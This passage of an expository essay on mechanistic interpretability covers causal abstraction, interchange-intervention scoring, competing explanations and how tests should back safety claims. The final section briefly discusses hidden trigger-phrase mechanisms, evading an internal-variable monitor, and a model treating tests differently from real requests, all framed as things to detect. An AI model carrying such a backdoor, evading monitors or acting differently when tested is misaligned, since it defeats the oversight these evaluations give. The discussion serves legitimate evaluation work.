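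The 2025 proof infers the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with some unknown probability. The researcher asks the agent to choose between two goals for 100 presses: the door opens more than r times, or at most r times. A competent agent picks "more than" when r is small and "at most" when r is large. If it switches at about r = 30, it is acting as if the probability were 0.3. Similar questions about other actions recover the rest of the environment's probabilities, with smaller errors when the agent can handle longer goals.

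This procedure uses only the agent's choices. A giant table listing the right choice for every goal would pass, and the researcher would extract the same model from it as from an agent that calculated probabilities. As with the circuits M and M\*, we can't tell from the answers alone what produced them. The theorems therefore don't restrict how a network encodes its model, or guarantee that the encoding is compact or that any particular kind of alignment map will find it.

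A network with a fixed number of weights can't store a table of every possible goal, so it has to reuse something across goals. This is some reason to expect compression, but the network could be reusing a few hundred overlapping heuristics rather than one compact algorithm.

The theorems also assume near-optimal performance across the whole set of tasks, and high average accuracy doesn't establish that. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios. Both groups correctly answered that soup on a stove gets warmer when someone turns the stove on, but they often answered incorrectly when the soup was on the table. People were also more accurate about who is north of Chicago than about who is north of a painting. People averaged 71% overall, so the theorems don't apply to them on these tasks, however capable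 they are in general.

Studdiford and Lupyan also found neurons in the models that track the abstract structure of a scenario and others that track its particular content. Perturbing them showed that the models' human-like answers came mainly from the content-tracking neurons rather than the structure-tracking ones. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, well above the people, but matched human answers less closely, so stronger models may depend less on content.

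## Generality as a matter of degree

When several algorithms each describe a network on part of its inputs, the binary view is that the network runs none of them, because a partial match doesn't count. On the graded view, a network can run an algorithm over some range of inputs and to some accuracy, and researchers should report both the range and the accuracy.

### The case for each view

The formal definitions support the binary view. In their theory paper, Geiger and colleagues call exact abstraction all-or-nothing, because a single failed intervention breaks it. The practical argument for this view is that knowing a network runs an algorithm should let people predict its behavior on inputs they haven't tested. If a calculator really adds column by column, it will get a 300-digit sum right, and nobody has to check. A network that matches column addition on 95% of swaps offers no such assurance,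 because the other 5% might include every sum that matters. On this view, a partial match mostly shows that the researcher has the wrong algorithm and still needs to find the one the network runs exactly.

An algorithm that matches a network exactly always exists, but it is often useless. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a network that the equality circuit M describes almost perfectly, except that the network treats one pair of different objects as the same and so gives a wrong answer. Adding that exception to M would make it fit exactly, and strictly speaking the network implements the modified algorithm instead of M. But by this standard no network ever makes a mistake, because each one correctly runs some odd algorithm. Calling the answer an error requires preferring M, the less accurate description. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that the simpler algorithm may also predict new cases better.

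In their 2021 study of sentence pairs, Geiger and colleagues didn't expect a perfect match, since training is approximate and even their best network got more than a tenth of the test wrong. A strict yes-or-no test would have failed both BERT and the BiLSTM, hiding the difference between them. Partial matches are useful in other sciences too, and engineers use the ideal gas law even though it is inaccurate for real gases. Similarly, we say that people who know column addition can add, even though they make mistakes on long sums.

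The binary and graded views can be reconciled, because a graded claim is a collection of claims that are each true or false, such as "this algorithm matches the network on these inputs with at most this much error." The binary view is right that a percentage alone supports few conclusions, since its meaning depends heavily on what it averages over.

### Accuracy and error

Accuracy is a function of the test distribution D:

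$$\mathrm{acc}(D) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[N(x) = f(x)\big]$$

where $N(x)$ is the network's answer and $f(x)$ the right one. The lookup version of M\*, for example, gets all 16 original inputs right, but only 37 of the 65 that contain a third symbol. If a share $q$ of the test inputs contains the new symbol, its accuracy is about $1 - 0.43q$. That is 96% when a tenth of the inputs are new and 57% when all of them are. A test made up only of the 28 inputs it gets wrong would give 0%. So "how accurate is this circuit?" has no answer until someone chooses D.

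The match between a network and an algorithm also depends on such choices. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, start from the two routes in the basic condition for abstraction. If the routes end in different states, the distance between the states is the error for input $x$ and intervention $i$:

$$e(i,x) = d\big(\tau(N_i(x)),\ A_{\tau(i)}(\tau(x))\big)$$

Here $d$ is a distance measure that the researcher picks, and it can ignore variables the researcher doesn't care about. Their strictest summary is the largest error over all inputs and interventions. A milder one averages the error over inputs and then takes the worst intervention. Another takes the probability that the error reaches some serious level β, again for the worst intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is milder than all of these because it averages over both inputs and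 interventions and counts every mismatch as equally bad.

These summaries can rank networks in opposite orders. Suppose two networks add numbers, and a swap should change each sum to a known value. After any swap, network P is off by 1 on 10% of inputs, and network Q is off by 100 on 0.1% of inputs.

| Measure | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 1 | 100 |
| Average error | 0.1 | 0.1 |
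| Chance of an error of 10 or more | 0 | 0.1% |
| IIA | 90% | 99.9% |

Someone who reads only the IIA would prefer Q. Someone who needs every answer to be roughly right would prefer P.

The worst case can be too strict, though. Beckers and colleagues use the example of setting a room to 70°F. In principle, someone could do this by superheating one corner and freezing the rest until the average was 70°F, and a theory of room temperature would then predict badly. People don't normally heat rooms this way, so the paper weights each low-level intervention by how likely it is to be the one that carries out the high-level change. Similarly, many activation patterns in a network correspond to "B1 = 0", and a researcher can count only the patterns that real inputs produce. The score then leaves out whatever the network would do in other states. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025)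 aggregates the error over environments as well as interventions, which suits someone who expects conditions to change.

An algorithm that specifies nothing can also easily have a low error. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) gives the extreme case of a high-level model with a single possible state, which carries no information but can have a lower error than a more detailed model. The error should therefore be reported with a measure of how much the algorithm specifies.

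### Two networks with the same score

Scope, the set of inputs on which an algorithm matches the network, is harder to define because each swap involves two inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* calls two inputs interchange-consistent if swaps in both directions between them give the output that the algorithm predicts, for every variable in the algorithm. A set of inputs is interchange-consistent if every pair in it is, and the algorithm matches the network exactly on such a set.

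Suppose a researcher runs every swap among 100 inputs. In one network, 70 of the inputs are all consistent with each other, the other 30 are all consistent with each other, and every mixed pair fails. The IIA is

$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58$$

In another network, each pair of inputs fails at random 42% of the time. Its IIA is also about 0.58.

The scores are equal, but a researcher can do much more with the 70/30 network. Labeling each of the 100 inputs with its group determines the outcome for all 4,950 pairs. The researcher can also look for what distinguishes the 30 inputs from the other 70 and perhaps predict a new input's group. In the random network, knowing the results for 4,949 pairs doesn't help predict the last one. Consistent sets arise there only by chance, and the largest usually contains about 11 inputs.

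The algorithm may not hold exactly on 70% of inputs in the 70/30 network, because swapping a location that has no effect on the output can produce the same pattern. Suppose the algorithm has one yes/no variable, which is yes on 70 inputs and no on 30, and changing it always changes the answer. If the researcher swaps such a location, every swap between inputs with the same value of the variable succeeds, because the algorithm predicts no change, and every mixed swap fails, because the algorithm predicts a change that doesn't happen. The idle value D1 in M\* behaved like this, with two perfectly consistent groups of eight inputs.

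A consistent set is therefore evidence for the algorithm only if some swaps inside the set ought to change the answer, and do.

### Finding the inputs on which an algorithm holds

Geiger and colleagues used part of this safeguard in 2021. They took 1,000 sentence pairs that the network classified correctly, ran all million swaps among them, and looked for the largest set in which every swap worked and at least one should have changed the answer. BERT had sizeable sets for almost every variable in the symbolic procedure, while the BiLSTM's sets were much smaller. However, requiring only one swap that should change the answer is a weak requirement, and a single failed swap between two inputs was enough to keep them out of the same set.

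*Bucketing the Good Apples* relaxes the exactness and adds a way to classify new inputs:

1. Keep only inputs that the network gets right, so that failures can't come from the network's own mistakes.
2. Propose an algorithm and find an alignment for it, for example with distributed alignment search (DAS).
3. Run swaps in both directions between every pair of inputs in a sample, and build a graph that links each interchange-consistent pair.
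4. Search for the largest group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. Remove it and repeat if necessary.
5. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

For 512 inputs, step 3 takes about 260,000 swaps. Finding the largest fully linked group in a graph is also too hard in general, so step 4 starts from ten well-connected inputs and adds others greedily, which can miss a larger group.

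The researchers tried this on a logic puzzle, a memory task and a set of geographical facts. The results are of very different value.

In the puzzle, GPT-2 small reads six symbols. It should answer "true" if the third differs from the fifth and the first differs from the sixth, or if the second equals the fourth. After fine-tuning, it was 99.7% accurate. The researchers deliberately began with a poor hypothesis, whose only variable was the final answer, and found a location in layer 7 with an IIA of about 0.78. The graph split the inputs according to whether the "and" part was true. When that part is false, the answer is whether the second symbol equals the fourth, so a location that holds only that comparison would look as if it held the answer.

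A calculation supports this reading. The "and" part is true for a quarter of random inputs, so its value differs between the base and source 37.5% of the time. If the location holds only the last comparison, a swap fails when the "and" values differ and the comparison is false in the source. That happens 19% of the time, which gives an IIA of 81%, close to what the researchers found.

Swaps inside the group where the "and" part is true test nothing, since the answer there is always "true" and no swap should change it. But the split showed the researchers which variable was missing. They added the "and" part to the algorithm, located it, and ran the procedure again on an earlier location, which separated the two halves of the "and" part. This recovered the whole formula, "(A and B) or C", in the order in which the network computes it. GPT-2 could have used the equivalent formula "(A or C)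 and (B or C)" instead, and its accuracy would have been the same.

In the memory task, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions such as "Who filled a cup?" with over 98% accuracy. The proposed variable is the position of the relevant sentence in the list. At layer 15, only 24% of pairs were consistent, but the procedure found a group of mostly questions about the first three sentences and the last one. Swaps within this group move the model between different positions, so a location that doesn't affect the answer couldn't have produced it. The group matches an earlier finding that the position mechanism works at the ends of the list and degrades in the middle.

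A classifier that used only the position selected new prompts on which the IIA was 90%. The IIA was 98% with a classifier that used features from a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once. These results are good evidence that the boundary is real. However, a classifier can raise its IIA by accepting fewer prompts, so the share it accepts matters as much as the IIA. The new prompts were also of the same kind as the old ones, so the boundary could still move if the wording changed, just as accuracy can change.

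In the geographical task, Llama-3.1-8B had to name the language people speak in a given city. A version of DAS designed to change the language without changing other attributes, such as the country or time zone, reached a held-out IIA of only 14.3%. In the graph, the English-speaking cities formed one group and the Spanish-speaking cities another, each with an IIA of about 98%. The other cities did not form a clear group.

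The learned coordinates may simply have no effect on the model's answer, rather than keeping a few coarse language clusters and losing the finer information, as the paper concludes. Swapping one English-speaking city for another should leave the answer at "English", so coordinates with no effect would give the same groups. The training method also rewards coordinates that leave other attributes unchanged, and coordinates with no effect meet that criterion automatically. The low IIA is more informative here than the 90% accuracy with which a classifier could predict a city's group. That accuracy shows only that the model's activations contain information about the city's language, which was not in doubt.

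The paper states that its method requires researchers to specify a task and a candidate algorithm first, and that its experiments mostly involved one variable at a time. The method also drops inputs that the network gets wrong, so its groups describe only the network's successes.

### Several algorithms for one network

If one algorithm describes a network on some inputs, other algorithms may describe it on the rest. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) combined algorithms in this way in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They start from the problem that a score of 70% could come from a mostly correct analysis or a completely misleading one.

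They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers X, Y and Z between 1 and 10, which it did perfectly, and then asked what each layer had computed so far. The candidates were a single number, the sum of two of them, or the total. Through layer 4, the network held the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the total remained. In between, X + Y and Z fitted better than the other candidates, but only the total fitted perfectly.

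The total always fits, because a variable that holds the whole answer can be swapped without revealing any step that led to it. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model. They then define a combined model, which assigns each input to one of the candidates. For example, it might say that the network adds X and Y first when X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first when X is 4 to 6, and does everything at once for larger X. The procedure is greedy:

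1. Set a threshold for faithfulness, which here means IIA.
2. For each candidate algorithm, find the largest group of inputs on which it meets the threshold.
3. Assign the biggest of these groups to its algorithm, remove those inputs, and repeat.
4. Give whatever is left to the trivial model.

The strength of a description is the share of inputs it does not leave to the trivial model. Strength trades off against faithfulness. A description that assigns every input to the trivial model is perfectly faithful but has zero strength, while one that assigns every input to a single detailed algorithm has full strength but more errors.

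At layer 7 of the adding network, combined models had more strength than single ones at faithfulness thresholds of 0.9 and above, but not at 0.8. The results were similar on a task with 64 possible logic expressions, which join two truth values X and Y with "and" or "or" and may negate X, Y or the result. With perfect faithfulness, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%.

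An idle location provides a baseline for those figures. At such a location, all inputs that share a value of a yes/no variable are consistent, so one algorithm would cover 50% of the 64 expressions perfectly. With those removed, an algorithm with a second yes/no variable would cover half of the rest, for 75% in total. The 88% result exceeds this baseline, but the 75% result does not. The locations evidently do something, because every candidate reached an IIA of 80% over all 64 inputs, and an idle location would reach at most 75%. But perfect coverage of half the inputs is weak evidence, because an idle location would achieve it too. The adding task has less of this problem. Its variables have many values, so an idle location would cover only a tenth of the inputs with the variable X.

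The number of algorithms in a combined model also matters, because adding algorithms can always extend the model to more inputs, and with one algorithm per input it covers all of them. In these experiments, the researchers chose the groups after seeing which swaps worked and described them by listing their members. A combined model can make predictions about new inputs only if a rule identifies which algorithm applies to an input before anyone runs the swaps, as the position rule does in the memory task.

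### Which inputs belong to the task

All of these measures require a set of inputs to be chosen first. For a child who can judge hierarchical equality with shapes and faces, the set could include only shapes and faces, or it could include all drawings, including arrows. If the child fails with arrows, Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that the original test didn't test the ability it was meant to test. The child's inner sense that two faces match would then represent sameness only within a limited domain, at best.

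That conclusion depends on a condition in their example: the child can already tell an up arrow from a down arrow. A child who can't would fail with arrows even if the rest of the procedure were perfectly general. The condition suggests that we can decide which inputs belong to a task, without looking at the result, by testing the components separately. If a child can distinguish the arrows and understands the instructions, arrows are a fair test. By the same rule, lira prices would be a fair test for a model that can read them.

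Some cases will remain unsettled because the task itself is vague. Two photographs of the same person taken ten years apart are alike in one respect and different in another, so a child who answers "different" hasn't shown a limit in ability. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that tasks are usually open-ended and that people often have only a vague idea of what a task includes. The same vagueness affects benchmarks for language models.

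Vagueness about which inputs belong to a task is harmless as long as researchers fix the set before they see the results. Otherwise they can respond to each failure by excluding the inputs involved, such as those with arrows, typos or long numbers, and still call the algorithm perfectly general over the rest.

### The lookup table objection

One could object that if generality is always relative to a set of inputs, it is worthless as a graded notion, because every lookup table is fully general over its own inputs. For example, the version of M built from small tables is right on all 16 original inputs and passes every swap among them, so its error is zero and its scope is complete.

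The objection is correct for those 16 inputs, since no measurement confined to them can show that a comparison is more general than a table. The designs differ in how many rows they need when a symbol is added. With $n$ symbols, a single table for hierarchical equality needs $n^4$ rows, which is 16 for two symbols, 81 for three and 10,000 for ten, so a third symbol adds 65 rows. The version of M with small tables needs only 5 new rows for each of its two pair comparisons, since the table that combines them always has four rows. A circuit that truly compares symbols needs no new rows, provided it can recognize the new symbol. The single table is therefore the least general design and the true comparison the most general, although all three give identical answers on the original inputs.

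Researchers can't count rows in a trained network, but they can measure something similar by training it briefly on questions that combine arrows with shapes and then testing it on arrows with faces. A network that compares each pair separately should carry over what it has learned, because it handles the faces as before, while a network that stores whole questions should not. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a good explanation should help to predict, among other things, how a network behaves after further learning. They argue that an algorithm predicts new cases only if the network itself, rather than an alignment map, can route new inputs into it.

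The objection holds for one kind of user, someone who knows every input the network will ever receive and has checked them all. For that person, a lookup table is as good as an algorithm.

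## What a conflict between tests shows

Hardly anyone can check every input that a network will receive, so people rely on tests instead. When a network fails one of them, it is tempting to reason like this:

1. If a network runs algorithm A, then A matches it under interchange interventions, ablating the parts that carry out A does the damage A predicts, and the network's behavior follows A on new inputs.
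2. At least one of these three things doesn't happen.
3. So the network doesn't run A.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other questions, including questions with the opposite answer, changed the preference by about 1% at most. The activations were nearly the same on every question, so they can't determine which option the model chooses. The neurons seem to supply a constant signal that the rest of the model depends on.

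Most conflicts are less clear, because there is a serious objection to each step.

### Whether running an algorithm guarantees a pass

A network that stores a variable twice can run A even though ablating one copy has no effect. Neuroscientists face the same problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, neurons on both sides of a motor area showed activity that predicted the movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, the activity pattern quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the wait ended. Either side could evidently maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

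A defender of A can therefore change the premise to "ablating every copy does the damage A predicts". This is more accurate but harder to test, because anyone who sees no damage can suppose that another copy exists. That supposition deserves weight only if it comes with a prediction, such as what will happen when both copies are ablated.

The premise also has an exception for behavior, since a network can run A correctly but give the wrong output after misreading the input. Interchange interventions have the opposite problem, because they can hardly ever count against A unless the researcher restricts the alignment map.

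### Whether the test really failed

Sometimes the test itself causes the failure. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing, but birds with permanent damage to the same region soon recover. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing disturbs the areas that receive signals from the region, so the loss of song doesn't show what the region does. Ablating part of a network can also put later layers in abnormal states, so a circuit that the network uses can get a lower faithfulness score than one it doesn't use.

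Another possibility is that the researcher ran too few interventions. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, proved how many a claim needs at minimum. They consider procedures that wrongly assert a claim with probability at most α, whatever the network is like. If such a procedure is sure to assert the claim when it is true, the average number of interventions it needs is at least

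$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

where $D^*$ measures how much information one intervention gives, on average, for distinguishing the network from the most similar network for which the claim is false. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of interventions is enough.

For example, suppose a researcher claims that swapping a set of attention heads transfers the source's answer more than 90% of the time, and accepts a 5% risk of error. If the true rate is 95%, the formula gives a minimum of about 180 swaps. If the true rate is 91%, it gives about 5,200, so a researcher who stopped after 200 swaps would probably fail to establish the claim even though it is true.

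He and colleagues tried this on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits, and 89% of the certifications took about as many resources as they had predicted. Certification is a good way to rule out sampling noise, but it can't show that a swap was the right thing to measure.

### Whether the failure covers the same inputs as the claim

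Even a real failure supports a conclusion only about the inputs on which it happened. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an interpretation may explain only some of what a model does, and that partial explanations are hard to reason about when causal abstraction is all-or-nothing.

In a second experiment by Yavuz, three small models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the film's main character. In 26 of 32 cases, the model then began its answer with the intermediate name, here Simba. Intervening on the same neurons also worked on rephrasings of the question but had much weaker effects on other two-step questions. So these neurons could matter for the Scar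 question without the model using them for two-step questions in general.

A failed test shows only that at least one of several assumptions is false. People disagree about which one to reject and about what "runs A" should mean.

### One fact and a bad test

On one view, a network's weights determine what it would do under every intervention, so there is a fact about whether it runs A, and a conflict shows that someone has misread a test. Past cases support this view. Jiang's conflict went away when the ablation removed every direction that held the variable, not just one. Makou and colleagues found that differently structured circuits for the copying task computed the same thing, and a smaller repetition of the study with subject-verb agreement gave the same pattern in all five models.

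He and colleagues looked for the smallest set of attention heads whose swap transfers the answer more than 90% of the time. In each of five models that shared GPT-2 small's design and differed only in random seed, exactly one pair of the 144 heads was enough. In GPT-2 small itself, the smallest set had three heads. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate, so nobody could have learned of this difference from their answers.

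But the answer depends on the threshold. At 95%, some of the five models need two heads and others need three. Knowing what a network does under every intervention also doesn't settle what to call it, as the dispute over the small circuit M\* shows.

### Cheap implementation and good explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard would reject the first premise. In their minimal sense, M\* implements M if the two fit under some permitted translation. This implies nothing about what happens when someone ablates a raw component, or about inputs outside the original set, so the tests disagree because only one of them tests implementation.

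They argue that if we only want to explain one exactly specified behavior of one system at one time, the translation seems to be enough, because it gives complete control over the algorithm's variables. But we nearly always want to predict behavior on new inputs too, and the explanation isn't enough for that.

This account makes "the network implements A" a weak claim, and readers may assume it means much more. The account also leaves open which translations to permit. Geiger, Harding and Icard suspect that the right limits on translation will differ between kinds of system and kinds of task.

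### One word for several requirements

The tests might also conflict because the claim they are meant to check is not fully specified. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) makes this argument about explanations that score or select the input features behind a single output. Researchers agree that such an explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the model's behavior, but their measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues trace these disagreements to three choices: which inputs to compare, what response counts in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results.

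Loan decisions illustrate the problem, because US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and high card balances add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points, and recent credit checks add 2.5. A common method splits the 4 points equally between the two interacting factors, so a notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and credit checks. Yet correcting either the credit history or the card balances would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. The notice is faithful if a reason is a factor with a large share of the responsibility, but not if it is something the applicant would gain most by changing, and more measurement can't decide between these definitions.

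The same diagnosis fits the tests of neural networks fairly well. The output depended on Yavuz's 12 neurons, but they didn't carry the answer. "These neurons are responsible for the answer" could mean that the output depends on them or that they carry the answer.

This has two limits. Shanklin and colleagues' framework covers only evaluations that change a model's input, so it would need an extension to cover ablation and interchange, which change the model's internal state. Shanklin and colleagues also distinguish unfinished definitions from errors in measuring a fixed quantity. If two researchers both want to know how much a network's ordinary answers depend on a component, and one sets the component to a value that breaks later layers, that researcher has made a measurement error.

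### Several algorithms that fit equally well

The most pessimistic view is that several incompatible explanations may pass every test, so we can't use the evidence to choose between them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

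They searched in two directions, first from circuits and then from algorithms. In the first search, they ran every possible subset of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. In the second search, they took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under interchange. They found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, some for each algorithm.

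When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

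A small made-up network shows how one circuit can have two readings:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x+y), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x+y-0.5), \qquad \text{output} = 3h_1 - 4h_2$$

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Each hidden neuron has three levels, depending on whether zero, one or two inputs are 1. We can therefore read h1 as "at least one" and h2 as "both", or the other way round. XOR is "at least one but not both", so both readings describe all four runs correctly.

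Swapping h1 between runs distinguishes the two readings. If we count any output above 0.5 as a 1, the reading with h1 as "at least one" correctly predicts the result for all 16 base-source pairs, and the reverse reading predicts only 6. So some of the 45,543 readings might fail an interchange test, but the 159 perfect mappings passed.

The figure of 159 probably overstates the number of competing explanations, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm at two locations as two conflicting explanations. A single mechanism that passes a variable from one layer to the next can fit at both locations. Still, two different algorithms got perfect scores on one network. The searches were separate, so the totals don't show how many explanations would pass every test.

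In larger models, researchers have to check whether different circuits amount to different explanations. Makou and colleagues' circuits were functionally interchangeable, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports circuits that were not.

Méloux and colleagues ask whether any of this matters. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, so someone who wants only prediction and control can use either. That reasoning holds for XOR, which has four possible inputs apart from noise. But when a task has unlimited inputs, two algorithms that agree on every input tested so far may differ on others.

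### Agreement between independent methods

Scientists often trust a result more when different methods lead to it. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls such results robust and explains their appeal with the mathematics of reliability. If an argument has three steps, each with a 20% chance of error, the whole argument goes wrong 49% of the time. Three independent arguments for the same conclusion, each with a 20% chance of error, all go wrong only 0.8% of the time.

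Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, give a more exact condition for two results to be independent. Once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one result must not change the probability of the other. We can multiply the results' likelihood ratios only if this condition holds. A result's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Methods can use different materials and theories and still fail this condition.

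Wimsatt's own warning comes from evolutionary biology. Almost all of twelve mathematical models of group selection, the idea that evolution favors some groups over others, implied that it rarely matters. Then the biologist Michael Wade found strong group selection in laboratory populations of flour beetles. When he checked the models, he found that their agreement came from five unrealistic assumptions, each of which worked against group selection. Every model made at least three of them.

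Robustness is also little help once methods disagree. *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (Stegenga, 2009) describes a dispute about influenza. Clinical experience suggested that it spreads only by close contact, while mathematical models, some animal studies and an outbreak on a grounded plane suggested that it can travel through the air. Collecting more kinds of evidence had produced this disagreement and couldn't resolve it. Stegenga adds that different methods often don't contradict each other directly, because their results are about different things and only background assumptions connect them. That seems true of the swap and the deletion whose results disagreed about Llama's carry variable.

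### How independent the three tests are

Interchange tests, ablations and accuracy on new inputs look like three different methods, but they often share prompts, interventions and hypotheses.

Using the same prompts for all three tests can remove most of the value of their agreement as evidence. Suppose that a network passes each test 90% of the time if it runs A and 30% of the time if it doesn't, and that a researcher is initially 20% confident that it runs A. One pass raises this to 43%, and three independent passes to 87%. Now suppose that in a fifth of the cases where the network doesn't run A, the prompts can't distinguish A from the real mechanism, so all three tests pass. If each test alone still has a 30% chance of passing by mistake, three passes raise confidence only to 47%.

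In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), three tests suggested that several attention heads had a clear role. Ablating the heads damaged the model's performance, a probe could read the relevant information from them, and restoring their activations on the same prompt repaired the damage. But their computation did not transfer cleanly from one prompt to another.

Two tests can also share an intervention. If a network answers every base input correctly and every swap at some location matches A, then A's predictions determine how many answers the swaps will make wrong. Resampling ablation with the same swaps must give that number, so it adds no evidence for A. Zero ablation, mean ablation and swaps of a larger region are more independent tests because they put the network in different states. They may still share a flaw, since all of them can produce states the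 network never reaches on its own.

Biologists once made a similar mistake with the mesosome, a supposed structure inside bacteria. They saw it with both light and electron microscopes, and in cells prepared in several ways. Most scientists now think it was an artifact, partly because new ways of fixing the cells became available.

Measuring accuracy on new inputs involves no intervention inside the network, so it is the most independent of the three tests. But the researcher usually chooses the new inputs with A in mind, so even this test depends on the hypothesis. The two internal tests also tend to share an assumption about how networks store variables. A linear alignment map and a linear probe can both miss a variable that the network stores in a nonlinear form. Their agreement would then come from the shared assumption, as it did among the models of group selection.

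Similarity between two tests makes their agreement less informative but can make a conflict easier to interpret. Yavuz's two ablations used the same neurons, questions and measure, and differed only in the replacement values, so the conflict had to come from those values. A conflict between an ablation on dollar prices and accuracy on lira prices is much harder to interpret, because the inputs, the intervention and the measure all differ. Running the same ablation on the lira prices would show whether the inputs are responsible.

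## Weighing the tests by the safety claim

More tests help only if someone has decided what the results are for. Suppose a shop wants a language model to approve or reject refund requests. Before relying on the model, its staff might want to establish any of five claims:

1. The model is reliable on a known range of inputs, such as requests like last year's.
2. The model is reliable beyond that range, for example when the shop starts selling in Turkey.
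3. The model contains no harmful mechanism, such as a hidden rule that approves any request containing a certain phrase.
4. Its developers have removed a capability, such as writing code for cyberattacks.
5. Staff can monitor an internal variable, such as one that tracks whether a request looks fraudulent.

| Claim | Strongest evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable on a known range | Accuracy on a random sample from the range | Interchange tests and ablations |
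| Reliable beyond it | Accuracy on shifted inputs, then an interchange test on the same inputs | Ablation on familiar inputs |
| No harmful mechanism | Attempts to trigger one, and searches that reliably find planted ones | A good fit to a benign algorithm |
| Capability removed | Determined attempts to recover it | Refusals, or a drop in accuracy after ablation |
| Variable can be monitored | Misses and false alarms on real traffic, including attempts at evasion | Interchange accuracy alone |

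### Reliable on a known range of inputs

As an illustration, suppose the staff draw 3,000 independent requests at random from the range and the model handles all of them correctly. If it failed on a share $p$ of requests, the chance of seeing no failures would be $(1-p)^{3000}$. That chance is 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

The staff can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, which still allows up to about 1,000 failures in a million requests.

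The bound holds only for requests drawn from the same distribution as the test sample. If 5% of future requests are of a kind that the sample left out, the overall failure rate could be as high as 5.1%. The bound doesn't cover customers who look for requests that fool the model, because their requests aren't a random sample. The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 requests were 100 rewordings of each of 30 templates, and the model treats all rewordings alike, there are effectively only 30 trials and the bound is 9.5%.

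A failed interchange test should barely change confidence in this claim, because the bound holds whether the model uses an algorithm or a collection of heuristics. However, internal evidence that the model treats tests differently from real requests should lower confidence, because the sample then didn't come from the range that matters.

### Reliable beyond the known range

Nobody can sample every possible shift, so the staff need a reason to extrapolate from the shifts they tested. An interchange test can provide one if the alignment map still works on the new inputs.

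How much a pass should raise confidence depends on how often networks that don't generalize would pass too. As a second illustration, take 100 networks that generalize and 100 that don't, so that the odds are even before any test. Suppose that 90 of the first hundred and 60 of the second pass a lenient test. Of the 150 that pass, 90 generalize, so a pass means 60% confidence. If only 10 of the networks that don't generalize pass a stricter test, a pass means 90%:

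$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.6, \qquad \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

An interchange test with a flexible alignment map is probably closer to the lenient test, because such maps can fit even untrained networks. Limiting the map and scoring it on new inputs should make the test stricter. The real rates are unknown, and estimating them would require a large collection of networks whose mechanisms researchers already know.

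If the model passes the interchange test on dollar prices but gets lira prices wrong, it is unreliable on lira prices, however good the fit. If it gets lira prices right but fails the interchange test, the claim still holds for lira, but the staff have one less reason to expect correct answers in untested currencies. They could also use counterfactual simulation to flag the new answers most likely to be wrong.

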